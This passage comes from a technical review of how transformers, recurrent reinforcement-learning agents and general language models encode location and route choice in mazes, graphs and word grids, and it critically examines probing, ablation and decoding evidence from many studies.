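The probe now reads 0, but half the signal remains in the number that the later layers use. Adding w would also change the second number, which is unrelated to the signal.

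The choice of which token to edit also matters. The probes on jirpy read the maze from the marker that opens the path, whereas Stan and Terry store each connection at its semicolon. If jirpy does the same, editing the marker would change only a copy, and later path tokens could still use the connections stored at the semicolons. A failed edit at the marker would therefore not show that the model ignores the map.

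*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found the same gap between reading and editing in a different kind of maze solver. The model is a transformer with 27 million parameters that receives a complete 30×30 maze and repeatedly refines a drawing of the whole path. It updates a low-level state several times per cycle and a high-level state once per cycle.

A linear probe on the high-level state predicted with 95.7% accuracy whether the drawn path was valid, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. Replacing the whole low-level state with the one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth of 16 rounds onwards. The low-level state therefore carries something essential about the path, but the probes did not find the directions the path depends on.

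This is not very surprising for path validity, because the model can draw a path without using a judgement about whether the finished path is valid. The probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, because the accuracy of always guessing "valid" would equal the share of valid paths.

Removing the 50 most active sparse autoencoder features lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 points, compared with 3.35 for 50 random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state. However, they ranked features by activity, while Spies and colleagues selected features for particular connections and checked for particular changes in the path. The large model might still have such features, and trying to open or close one wall at a time would be a better way to find them.

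### Following the route through the layers

Connection features show how a model stores the maze, but not how it finds the path. The most detailed early account of path-finding is *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), in which Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer model on shuffled lists of the connections in trees with 16 places. The model had to write the path from the root to a chosen dead end, and it was right for 99.7% of new trees.

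The first layer again joins the two ends of each connection. A probe for the full connection at the token of its second place had an F1 of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The model also copies the target to the last token, where each of the next layers moves one level up from the target towards the root. The model has six layers, so it can cover at most five steps this way.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same place at the relevant level above the target. If the head only looks up that place, the swap should not reduce the model's performance. After the swap, the model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps.

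For longer paths, the model climbs from several places at once. It stores the resulting stretches of path at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the last token. Replacing the activity at the storage tokens had no effect for paths of up to four steps, little effect at five steps and a large effect beyond that.

The last two layers also look at the places directly below the current one, which are the legal moves down the tree. Probes for these places had an F1 of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The model favours the ones that are not dead ends, which gives it a reasonable guess when the route is too long to trace. Here, part of the route back from the target comes before the affordance code. (The analysis covers only prompts that list the lowest connections first, although the model also trained on other orders.)

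In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found a more parallel method in six-layer models that search directed graphs, where each connection runs in only one direction. Each place's token stores a set of places reachable from it. If the set for place 1 contains place 3, and the set for place 3 contains place 5, the next layer can add place 5 to the set for place 1. In the best case, the sets double at every layer.

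To test this, they changed individual attention weights and input tokens on 2,000 graphs and reconstructed which attention steps each prediction depended on. This kind of merging accounted for almost all the examples in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. The trained models did not always merge the largest sets available, which may explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could solve searches of 13 and 14 steps but no longer ones.

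Merging could also explain how Fang and Rajan's three-layer model marks the route in a tree maze. Climbing one level per layer would cover only three steps of a six-step path, but merging stretches so that their length doubles at each layer could cover eight. Such a method is hard to learn, however. As Saparov and colleagues increased the size of the graphs, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero, and using larger models did not reliably help.

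The difficulty seems to lie in training rather than in what a transformer can represent. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that suitable weights let a transformer with k layers look ahead

1 + 2^(k − 3) steps

for any k of at least 3. That gives nine steps for six layers and 513 for 12. They also proved that a single layer needs far more capacity on densely connected graphs than two layers, the first of which joins the ends of each connection. This may be why the trained models so often begin with that step.

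The layer at which a model combines connections also depends on how dense the graph is. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a five-layer model often combined the relevant connections in layer 1 or 2 on sparser graphs and around layer 3 on denser ones. The prompts showed parts of one larger graph, and in some runs the model memorised that graph before it learned to follow the prompt, so a model given a map in its prompt may not be using it.

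A model can also choose a route without tracing it step by step. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models that find shortest paths on graphs of up to 10 places with 99.42% accuracy. The first layer gives similar vectors to connections that are close together in the graph. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the connections at the current place and others to those at the target. Cohen and colleagues infer that the model takes the connection at the current place that is nearest to a connection at the target.

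The distances between the model's connection vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with distances computed from the smoothest patterns of the Laplacian of a graph of connections rather than places. But as on the square grid, mixing the vectors of neighbours could produce this geometry. The match also came from averaging over 100 relabelled copies of each graph.

An ordinary program that implements the inferred method found the shortest path 99.32% of the time, close to the model's accuracy. But the program could use a different number of patterns for each graph, and Cohen and colleagues counted how many it needed to succeed. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the model and the program make the same choices. A better test would use graphs where the nearest connection by this measure is not on a shortest path, because a model that uses the method should make the same mistakes as the program.

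## Recurrent agents that forage and explore

An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives rewards instead of correct next tokens, so its training data doesn't specify the right move. Several groups have examined recurrent agents trained this way, but none has found a clear shift from a location code in early layers to an action-related code in later ones. Some of the agents have only one recurrent layer, and in the main agent with several, the researchers measured movement but not location.

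Like the recurrent networks trained on grid walks, these agents carry all their memory in a hidden state, whereas a transformer can attend to earlier tokens again at every layer. A change in the hidden state over time may mean only that the agent has moved or received new information, while a change across layers within one step shows how the network uses the information it has to produce an action.

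A single recurrent state can encode both location and action. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes an agent that steers a simulated uncrewed aircraft past other aircraft. Linear probes on its LSTM state scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the aircraft's own location and 0.91 for its next action. The action score is higher because the output layer selects the action from this state. The two scores don't show which the network computes first.

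### The virtual rodent

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to separate the levels of a recurrent agent. They built a simulated body from measurements of laboratory rats, with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and a camera on its head. One network learned four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching an orb twice about 800 milliseconds apart. The network had to identify the task from the camera images.

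The network has an LSTM core followed by one to three LSTM policy layers. The core learns to estimate future reward, and the policy layers learn to choose actions. The policy receives the core's output, but the training signal for actions does not flow back into the core. Shortcuts also carry visual features and sensory signals from the body directly to the policy.

Activity in the core typically varies over 1 to 10 seconds, and activity in the policy layers over less than a second. To find out what each level encodes, Merel and colleagues sorted moments of behaviour into 50 clusters, then checked whether clusters with similar movements also had similar network activity. The policy layers reflected fast movements more strongly, while the core reflected movement only moderately, and slow movements more than fast ones. The core's activity also differed more between tasks, while the policy layers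 reused some patterns across tasks, for example when the rodent ran.

They then applied PCA to activity within single tasks and looked for rotation with a variant called jPCA. It takes the first six principal components, x, and fits

dx/dt = Mx, with Mᵀ = −M

The condition on M allows only rotation, in up to three planes, each with its own frequency. Activity in the core rotated more slowly than activity in the policy layers. In the foraging maze, activity in the core's two main planes tracked when the agent reached an orb and when it discovered new ones. Activity in the policy layers' main planes tracked features of locomotion, such as the phase of each stride.

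The rotation is expected. Running repeats the same movements, so activity that follows the stride must return to where it started, and jPCA selects the planes where rotation is most visible. The difference in frequency is more informative, and it agrees with the timescales measured without jPCA.

Inactivating units also had different effects in the policy layer and the core. In the double-touch task, Merel and colleagues inactivated selected units by holding them at their average activity. Inactivating 64 of the 128 units in the final policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that one agent used to reach the orb. With core units inactivated, the agent could still jump but sometimes missed the orb. Across several numbers of inactivated units, success fell less when the units were in the core.

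In the reverse experiment, they overwrote a layer's state with the average activity recorded during a chosen behaviour. This could make the rodent spin, most reliably when they stimulated layers near the motor output. Stimulating the core rarely produced a spin but occasionally caused dashes like those the agents made when searching for orbs. The effect also depended on the rodent's posture and what it was already doing.

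Inactivating the core has a weaker effect partly because the shortcuts still supply the policy with vision and body senses. Much of the division of labour also comes from the training. A core that learns to predict reward should track slow events such as finding an orb, and Merel and colleagues note that their findings match the two training objectives.

The differences between the policy layers are better evidence that depth matters, since all these layers learned from the same objective. In agents with three policy layers, the first layer encoded slow features of behaviour more strongly, and the last encoded fast features more strongly. But even the last layer did not strongly encode movements or forces.

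Merel and colleagues found a progression from task and reward to movement. They did not test whether the core encodes the rodent's location in the maze, so their results do not show a shift from location to action. Probing every level for the rodent's location while it forages would show whether a location code forms and where it fades.

### Foraging with an extra objective for location

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, measured location directly. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96×96 grid in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. It sees only the 9×11 cells around it. Food patches run out and refill slowly, so the agent has to leave them and return later. Every episode takes place in a new arena. The reward depends on health, food, water and energy, and is highest when all four are above half. (The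 text says that the reward is positive only in that case, but by the published formula it stays positive with two of the four below half.)

The agent has a single GRU layer with 512 units. In the main experiments, an extra output also had to predict the agent's location p relative to its starting point in the centre of the arena. Training added the squared error

|p̂ − p|²

to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.025. The outputs for location, action and expected reward all read the same hidden state. ForageWorld therefore can't show a shift across recurrent layers, but it can show whether learning to act from reward also produces a location code.

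Without the extra objective, linear decoding of location fell to chance, and the agent performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The difference between arenas makes sense because the agent's view covers about 17% of a 24×24 arena, one of the sizes Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried, but only 1% of a 96×96 arena.

They attribute the worse performance to the missing location code. That is plausible, but the extra objective also gives the network a precise error at every step, which could help it learn a better memory in general. An agent with an extra output for something other than location, such as the time since its last meal, would be a useful control.

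It is also unclear how much the objective changes the agent's behaviour. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, write that the objective induces complex, animal-like behaviour. But in the original paper's appendix, removing the objective had little effect on movement patterns. The evidence is therefore stronger for a benefit in large arenas than for a new style of exploration.

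Other recurrent agents learn from reward to track their location when the task is hard to solve another way. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), agents had to stop at a rewarded place on a track. If a cue marks the place, the agent can learn to stop at the cue. If there is no cue, the agent does best by adding up its own movements (path integration) and comparing the result with the remembered location of the reward. The agents learned both strategies.

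### What the foragers remember

The ForageWorld agents begin each episode with loops that start and end near the centre and gradually cover more of the arena. Later they travel more directly between food patches they have already found. Their weights stay fixed during an episode, so this change comes from what they store in the hidden state. Agents without recurrent memory often get stuck in small loops and die much sooner.

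Simmons-Edler and colleagues also tested what makes an agent return to a particular patch, using 7,978 decisions by five agents. The two strongest predictors were how recently the agent had visited the patch and how many cows (the agents' food) it had seen there. Their coefficients had magnitudes of about 0.6 and 0.5, compared with less than 0.1 for every other predictor, such as the rate of predator encounters.

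These preferences may not come from a detailed memory of each patch. A recently visited patch is usually close by, and the analysis did not account for distance. It also counted a patch as chosen only when the agent later ate there. Patches with many cows offer more chances to eat, so even an agent that wandered at random would seem to prefer them.

### Decoding the past and the future

To measure how far the agent's memory and planning extend, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict its past and future locations from its current hidden state. They fitted the decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The decoders predicted locations better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Pruning about 90% of the network's connections improved decoding without reducing the agent's performance.

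They interpret the future decoding as evidence of implicit planning, but the current location alone already predicts a good deal about the future one. They defined chance using the agent's average displacement, which may mean the error of assuming that the agent stays where it is. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of σ² and its values now and later have a correlation of ρ. The mean squared errors are then

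staying put: 2σ²(1 − ρ)

best linear prediction from current location: σ²(1 − ρ²)

The second error is (1 + ρ)/2 times the first, so it is smaller whenever the correlation ρ is below 1, and 25% smaller when ρ is 0.5. This is because an agent near the eastern edge will, on average, be further west later. A state that held only the current location would therefore beat this baseline even if it held no plan, and by the same reasoning it would also appear to hold a memory of the past.

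Training explicitly rewards encoding the current location, so a decoder that reads the hidden state should be compared with one that receives only that location and the last few moves. If the hidden-state decoder predicted future locations much better, the hidden state would have to contain information about where the agent is going. A clearer test would place agents at the same location with the same recent moves but different needs, such as hunger and thirst, and check whether the hidden-state decoder predicts different destinations.

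The decoders could recover location relative to the starting point but not relative to the agent's own body. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard this as a preference for a fixed frame of reference. However, the extra objective trained exactly that frame. The failure to decode the other one is also ambiguous, because changing frames requires the agent's heading θ:

forward coordinate = x cos θ + y sin θ

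This multiplies location by heading. A hidden state could encode both separately, and a linear decoder still could not compute their product.

One decoder worked across many arenas, which suggests that the agent represents location along the same axes in each. This is stronger evidence than the kernel alignment in Fang and Rajan's gridworlds, which cannot distinguish shared axes from rotated ones. But the training objective explains much of this result too, because the extra output has to decode location with the same weights in every arena.

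### A ring in the hidden state

Agents trained only to shorten their routes can also produce orderly PCA plots. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied a GRU agent with 128 units in 10×10 mazes. The agent saw only the 3×3 cells around it. When it reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned on the next attempt. An evolutionary algorithm favoured networks whose final route was short. In 10,000 new mazes, the trained agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its last route scored 0.92 for closeness to the shortest route.

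To exclude the wandering of early attempts, Jin and Jia collected hidden states while the agent repeated a near-optimal route or while they repeatedly fed it the observations from such a route. PCA often showed these states as a ring. States with the same direction lay close together on the ring, and distance from the goal sometimes corresponded to distance from its centre.

Jin and Jia caution that a ring in two dimensions does not establish what the full hidden state encodes. Their sampling method gives a further reason for caution. If the agent repeats a route every T steps and its hidden state repeats too, the state traces a closed loop whatever it represents. The simplest example is a clock:

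h(t) = (cos(2πt/T), sin(2πt/T))

This state forms a perfect circle and encodes only the stage of the route. On any one route, the stage also determines the location, the direction and the next move, so colouring the points by direction would also produce an orderly pattern. Comparing moments when the goal lies in the same direction but a wall forces a different next move could separate these codes.

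The loops are also less stable than the paper suggests. It gives growth rates of −0.1 to −0.4 as typical of mature, stable cycles, where a negative rate means that small disturbances shrink. But the measured rates peaked at about −0.004. If that is a rate per step, a disturbance would take about 170 steps to halve. The peak was +0.028 in an untrained network, so training did make the dynamics more stable, but the trained loops attract nearby states only weakly.

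To look beyond two dimensions, Jin and Jia turned each route into a blurred 21×21 image and used canonical correlation analysis to compare the images with the hidden states. This method finds the weighted sum of the 128 units and the weighted sum of the 441 pixels that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first five to ten pairs had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or higher.

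With so many weights to adjust, unrelated data can also give high correlations. For n independent samples, the highest is approximately

√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)), where a = 128/n and b = 441/n

The 4,000 samples in the paper's example give a chance level of 0.50. Samples from repeated loops are far from independent, and if these were equivalent to only 1,000 independent samples, the chance level would be 0.89. Jin and Jia repeated the analysis in other mazes but do not report fitting the weights on one set of routes and testing them on another. For the random-network baseline, the text gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, but a figure caption describes strong correlations in the first few pairs.

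Their interventions are more convincing. The agent normally settled on a successful route after about 250 steps, but it needed only about 50 when they inserted the hidden state from the best route. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the hidden-state directions most correlated with the route images and randomised the rest. When they randomised the correlated directions instead, it again needed about 250.

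These directions therefore carry information that helps the agent navigate. Jin and Jia write in their introduction that disturbing the directions doubles path length and halves success, but in the detailed results the agent only loses the advantage of the inserted state and returns to its normal speed. The inserted state came from an agent that already knew the route, so the helpful information could be a remembered series of moves, a map of the walls or the direction of the goal, and the experiment doesn't show which.

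### Grid cells in a transformer's position encodings

A transformer can also get its location code from recurrence. In *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) trained a transformer to predict what a walker will see after each move. As in Baumgartner and colleagues' walks, what the walker sees at each place changes between environments but the rules of movement stay the same, so the model has to recognise when a series of moves has brought the walker back to an earlier place.

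Whittington and colleagues replaced the usual positional encoding with a vector e that changes with each move:

e(t+1) = σ(e(t)Wₐ)

Here Wₐ is a learned matrix for move a, and σ is an activation function. Training can therefore make the encoding represent location, so two visits to the same place can have the same encoding even though they occur at different positions in the sequence.

Attention uses these encodings to decide which earlier moment to consult, and what the walker saw at that moment as the information to retrieve:

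y(t) = softmax(ẽ(t)Ẽᵀ/√d)X̃

where ẽ(t) is the current encoding after a learned projection, Ẽ holds the earlier projected encodings, X̃ holds what the walker saw at those moments, and d is the width of the encodings. If the current encoding matches one from an earlier visit, attention returns what the walker saw then.

After training, some units in the encodings resembled grid cells and some resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across space. The paper displays active units with a grid score above 0, although researchers usually require a score of 0.3 to 0.5 before calling a unit a grid cell.

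A simplified encoding shows why striped and hexagonal patterns are useful. Two units have activity cos(k·x) and sin(k·x), where x is the location and k sets the direction and spacing of the stripes. Moving by d rotates the pair by the angle k·d, regardless of the starting location. The rotations for equal steps north, east, south and west cancel, so the encoding returns to its starting value when the loop closes. Each unit is a band cell, and adding three such waves at 60° to one another gives the hexagonal pattern of a grid cell.

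*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, describes the same requirement, that a given movement should update the code by the same operation at every location. The dot product of two such encodings also depends only on the displacement between the two places and is highest when they are the same, so attention can use it to find an earlier visit. Rotary encoding in the maze solver Terry is similar, but rotates by sequence position rather than by movement through the world. This argument explains why waves work well, but not why training would favour hexagonal patterns over other combinations of waves.

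Whittington and colleagues also found activity resembling that of place cells in the attention weights. Each weight belongs to one stored memory, and the model generally adds a memory only when that combination of place and sight is new, so a weight is high mainly near the place where its memory formed. Place-like activity is therefore almost a consequence of the design, provided the encodings distinguish places well.

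*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trained a single recurrent network to predict its next sensory observation from distorted earlier observations and its own movement. The network developed both grid and place fields in its hidden layers.

In Whittington and colleagues' model, the grid and band patterns form in the encodings, which the network updates after each move before attention uses them. The model applied only one transformer block, so the patterns are not evidence that location emerges gradually through a transformer's layers. The Foraging Model's encodings mark only sequence position, so its layers must compute location. The training targets also differ. Whittington and colleagues' model receives the walker's moves and predicts what the walker will see, so its output layer does not need to group places by their legal moves or by the next move.

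## General language models reading a grid

Most of the models discussed so far learned from walks, mazes or taxi rides. General language models learn mainly from ordinary text and receive a particular grid for the first time in the prompt, so their training did not specifically train them to encode location. Researchers have still found grids and coarse maps in their hidden states, but it is often unclear whether the models use them.

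### A grid of unrelated words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid and generated random walks over them. The prompt contained only the words in the order of the walk, without directions, and Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next word. They averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and applied PCA to the averages. When the prompt was long enough, the averages after layer 26 of 32 formed the grid.

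The new arrangement was clearest in the deeper layers. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, consistent with their ordinary meanings, but almost opposite each other at layer 26, consistent with their positions on the ring. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two principal components still showed the usual week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict the shuffled neighbours, so the largest components were not the best guide to its predictions.

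The grid at layer 26 doesn't look like a code for the next move. In this format, a move is the next word. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, all the neighbours of a white square are black, so neighbouring words never share a possible next word, while words two steps apart always do. If the vectors held only next-word probabilities, with an unrelated direction for each word, the largest component would separate black squares from white ones and carry a little over a fifth of the variance. In the actual plot, neighbours lie side by side instead.

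To track the grid as the prompt grew, Park and colleagues used a measure called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Park and colleagues proved that if the vectors have the lowest possible energy without all collapsing together, their first components are the graph's smoothest patterns. On a grid, these are the cosine-shaped patterns described earlier. Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect minimises this energy as it reads.

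The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. But their accuracy measure is lenient because it adds up the probabilities of all the current word's neighbours. On the grid, the previous word is always one of those neighbours, so a model that always predicted a return to the previous word would score 100%.

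They also considered whether the model might just copy neighbours from earlier in the prompt. For n words and a prompt of length l, they estimated the chance that the current word has occurred before as

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

On a 25-word grid, a copying model's estimated accuracy reaches 87% after 50 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly instead, so Park and colleagues rejected copying as the explanation. However, the estimate assumes that a copying model predicts perfectly after seeing a word once, or twice in a second version, whereas a real copying mechanism could become more confident with each repetition. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on 3×3 and 4×4 grids and uses its reference points more cautiously, to mark when copying becomes possible.

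### Copying earlier words and mixing neighbours

A reply in 2026 argued that copying explains both the accuracy and the grid. The proposed mechanism, an induction circuit, uses two kinds of attention head:

1. At each word, a previous-token head adds information about the word before it. In "apple bird", the vector at "bird" then also records that "apple" came first.
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head looks for tokens that record "apple" as their previous word. It finds "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

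In a random walk, the copied word is always a legal next step. After repeated visits to "apple", the circuit can use several of that word's neighbours.

The reply ranks all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how much they behave like induction heads and like previous-token heads on repeated text, then sets the outputs of the top heads of each kind to zero. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy fell sharply but still rose with longer prompts. Without the top previous-token heads, accuracy levelled off as prompts got longer. Removing 32 random heads made little difference. The grid still appeared in PCA without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads, so the model can have a clear grid and still predict poorly.

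Because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour, previous-token heads could produce the grid by mixing neighbours' vectors, as in the earlier 4×4 example. The researchers showed the same effect with 16 random vectors. Individual hidden states in Llama also fit this account. The vectors for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, while those for "math" after "egg" formed a separate cluster.

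Mixing also explains the falling energy. The most direct way to lower the Dirichlet energy is to move each vector slightly towards its neighbours:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + c Σ (hⱼ − hᵢ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of word i, and c is a small number. Mixing neighbouring vectors does nearly the same thing. A drop in energy is therefore no evidence that the model searches for the structure of the graph.

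The ablations are strong evidence that the grid alone is not enough for good predictions, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because no ablation both removed the grid and left accuracy intact. Park and colleagues reported that changing the hidden states along the plotted components affected the predictions. But these components also help identify the current word, which a copying circuit needs to find earlier visits.

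Simple mixing also doesn't explain the timing, as the reply acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only much later. Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens, or about three visits per word, so better averaging can't explain why the grid keeps improving over many hundreds of words.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for its conclusion that the model it tested does not rely on copying alone. The prompts contained walks on a 6×6 grid followed by a short new test walk, and one condition was meant to separate copying from knowledge of the graph. Such tests also have to exclude copying in reverse. If a prompt contains "sand sun" but never "sun sand", an attention head that retrieves the word before an earlier "sun" still finds a legal next step. A harder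 test would use two neighbours that never appear next to each other in either order, because the model would have to infer their connection from the rest of the grid.

### Using the grid for another task

If the grid works as a map, the model should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model) and grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They first confirmed that the hidden states generally came to reflect the layout.

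They then changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the model's answer began with the walk, so the model predicted the next word directly from the walk's last word. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably predicted a legal next word in the first condition but struggled in the second, even with walks of 1,500 words. Their hidden states nevertheless reflected the layout about equally well in both conditions.

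The copying account would predict this failure. An induction head works from the current token, which in the second condition is a formatting marker instead of a place, so the model would have to retrieve the last word of the walk and then look up its neighbours.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two places down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the 4×4 grid. A model could get 33% on either the one-step or the two-step rule by guessing. For the one-step rule, it could pick a random neighbour from the walk. The two-step rule pairs each of the eight words in the top two rows with one in the bottom two. Six examples and the question contain 13 of the 16 words, so the model could pick at random from the remaining three.

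The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, with some above 75% on the 4×4 grid, so learning a rule from examples was not their only difficulty. Their representations of the words also reflected the layout less clearly in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning they can be decoded but help little with a new task. Four frontier reasoning models from 2025 did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

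*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, as its title suggests. It tested seven models on moving two places to the right, including on a 4×4 grid. In the Qwen3 models it examined, the relative arrangement of the places stayed largely the same as the number of demonstrations grew. The guessing baseline matters here as well. After k different demonstrations from one 4×4 grid, choosing among the unused words is right with probability

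1/(15 − 2k)

This rises from 7% with no demonstrations to 100% with seven, so accuracy on this task can improve with more demonstrations even if the model doesn't use the grid.

### Places linked in pairs

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether language models can infer relations that a prompt implies but doesn't state. They used 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two statements about three people, places or things, and a question. For example, if the library is east of the museum and the museum is east of the station, is the station west of the library? The 14 kinds of task included family trees, ages and three spatial relations, but none involved navigating a grid. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the unstated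 relation, even with made-up names.

Qin and colleagues then combined hidden states from different prompts, in what they call mosaic experiments. They replaced the states at selected tokens in all layers at once, held the result fixed and asked the model a question. This method shows what information the states carry together, but not which layer supplies it.

In the first experiment, the second prompt had the same structure but different names. For example, it might place a bridge east of a school and the school east of a park. Qin and colleagues would then replace the states for the first "museum" with those for "school". The models treated the new name as if it had taken over the old one's role, which in this example is west of the library and east of the station. If the states for "school" had recorded "west of the bridge", the models should still have connected the school with the bridge.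 The states therefore combine a name with an abstract role in the structure.

The combination is roughly a sum:

state(name, role) ≈ name part + role part

Subtracting a model's state for a name in one role from its state for the same name in another role leaves only the difference between the roles. In most tasks, adding this difference to one item in another prompt and subtracting it from a second item made the models behave as if the two items had swapped roles. The exceptions were all in tasks about order. Qin and colleagues' examples of these appear to be the three spatial relations, judging by the sequence of the results.

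Another experiment tested whether the models compute coordinates as they read. The second prompt reversed the first statement, putting the library west of the museum, but left the second statement unchanged. Qin and colleagues copied the states for the end of the second statement, including "station", into the original prompt. If these states held a location computed from both statements, answers about the library and the station should follow the reversed prompt. Most answers followed the original prompt, so the models mainly store each relation separately and combine the relations when a question requires it.

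There were exceptions, especially in family trees, where some answers followed the other prompt. The spatial version is also harder to interpret because the models do not reliably answer "Unknown" when the order of two places is unknown, as when the library and the station are both west of the museum.

The last experiments concerned keys, which determine which tokens a head attends to, and values, which the head retrieves from those tokens. The models could still answer when information about names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but not with the reverse. This fits a process in which the model uses a name to find a role, follows the relations between roles, and then retrieves the name for the answer. Qin and colleagues switched from keys to values halfway through the Gemma and Llama models, but had to switch about two thirds of the way through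 the Qwen models.

In Gemma 3 27B, about 200 keys and values, or 1% of the total, were enough to carry the names, and they were spread across many layers. Editing some of them created inconsistent memories. After one edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother.

These experiments show that language models can do more than copy a neighbouring word, because the prompt never states the relation between the library and the station, but they do not directly test the copying explanation of the word grid. Copying may still contribute, since many of the keys that identify a name are at the token just after it, and Qin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may have put the information there. Their results also favour stored links over a shared coordinate system, so they give little reason to treat the word grid as a set of coordinates.

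### Before and after written reasoning

A language model can also receive the whole grid as text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells, with symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal. At each step, the model wrote its reasoning and then chose to move up, down, left or right.

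Probes were trained on the three formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, at layers 7, 15 and 23. Each probe received the hidden state and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what the cell contained. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was right for 75.7% of cells and a linear probe for 39.1%. The nonlinear probe usually marked several cells around the agent and the goal. Its best guess for the position of each was less than two steps off on average, even on 15×15 grids, but it recovered the walls less well.

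Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The form of the linear probe gives a simpler reason for its low score. For each type of cell c, the probe computes

score = w · h + ax + by + k

where w, a, b and k are fixed after training. The hidden state can raise or lower the score for "wall", but only by the same amount everywhere on the grid. The probe therefore can't draw scattered walls, however clearly the hidden state encodes them. A separate linear probe for each cell, like those Ivanitskiy and colleagues used for maze walls, would be a fairer test.

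The nonlinear score also needs a baseline. If every grid has an outer wall, as the examples in the prompt do, a probe can learn from the coordinates alone that the border cells are walls. On an 11×11 grid, the outer wall takes up 40 of the 121 cells.

Information about the goal was already present at layer 7. The map was most accurate at layer 15, and its overall accuracy had fallen by layer 23. This peak resembles the location code in the middle layers of the Foraging Model. But Arghal and colleagues did not report how well the next action could be decoded at each layer, so there is no evidence that an action-related code replaced the map.

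The clearer shift came between the end of the prompt and the end of the written reasoning:

| What the probe decodes | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the cells | 75% | 60% |
| Next action | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| First five actions, all correct | 7.3% | lower |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a reorganisation from a broad map and longer plans towards the next action. However, the shift occurs across tokens, not across successive layers processing the same input. Between the two measurements, the model has written and read a passage of reasoning, which may state the chosen move outright. If it does, later tokens can retrieve the move from the text, much as Fang and Rajan's model retrieves marked steps from its memory tokens. The change therefore doesn't show that the network turns location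 into action across its layers.

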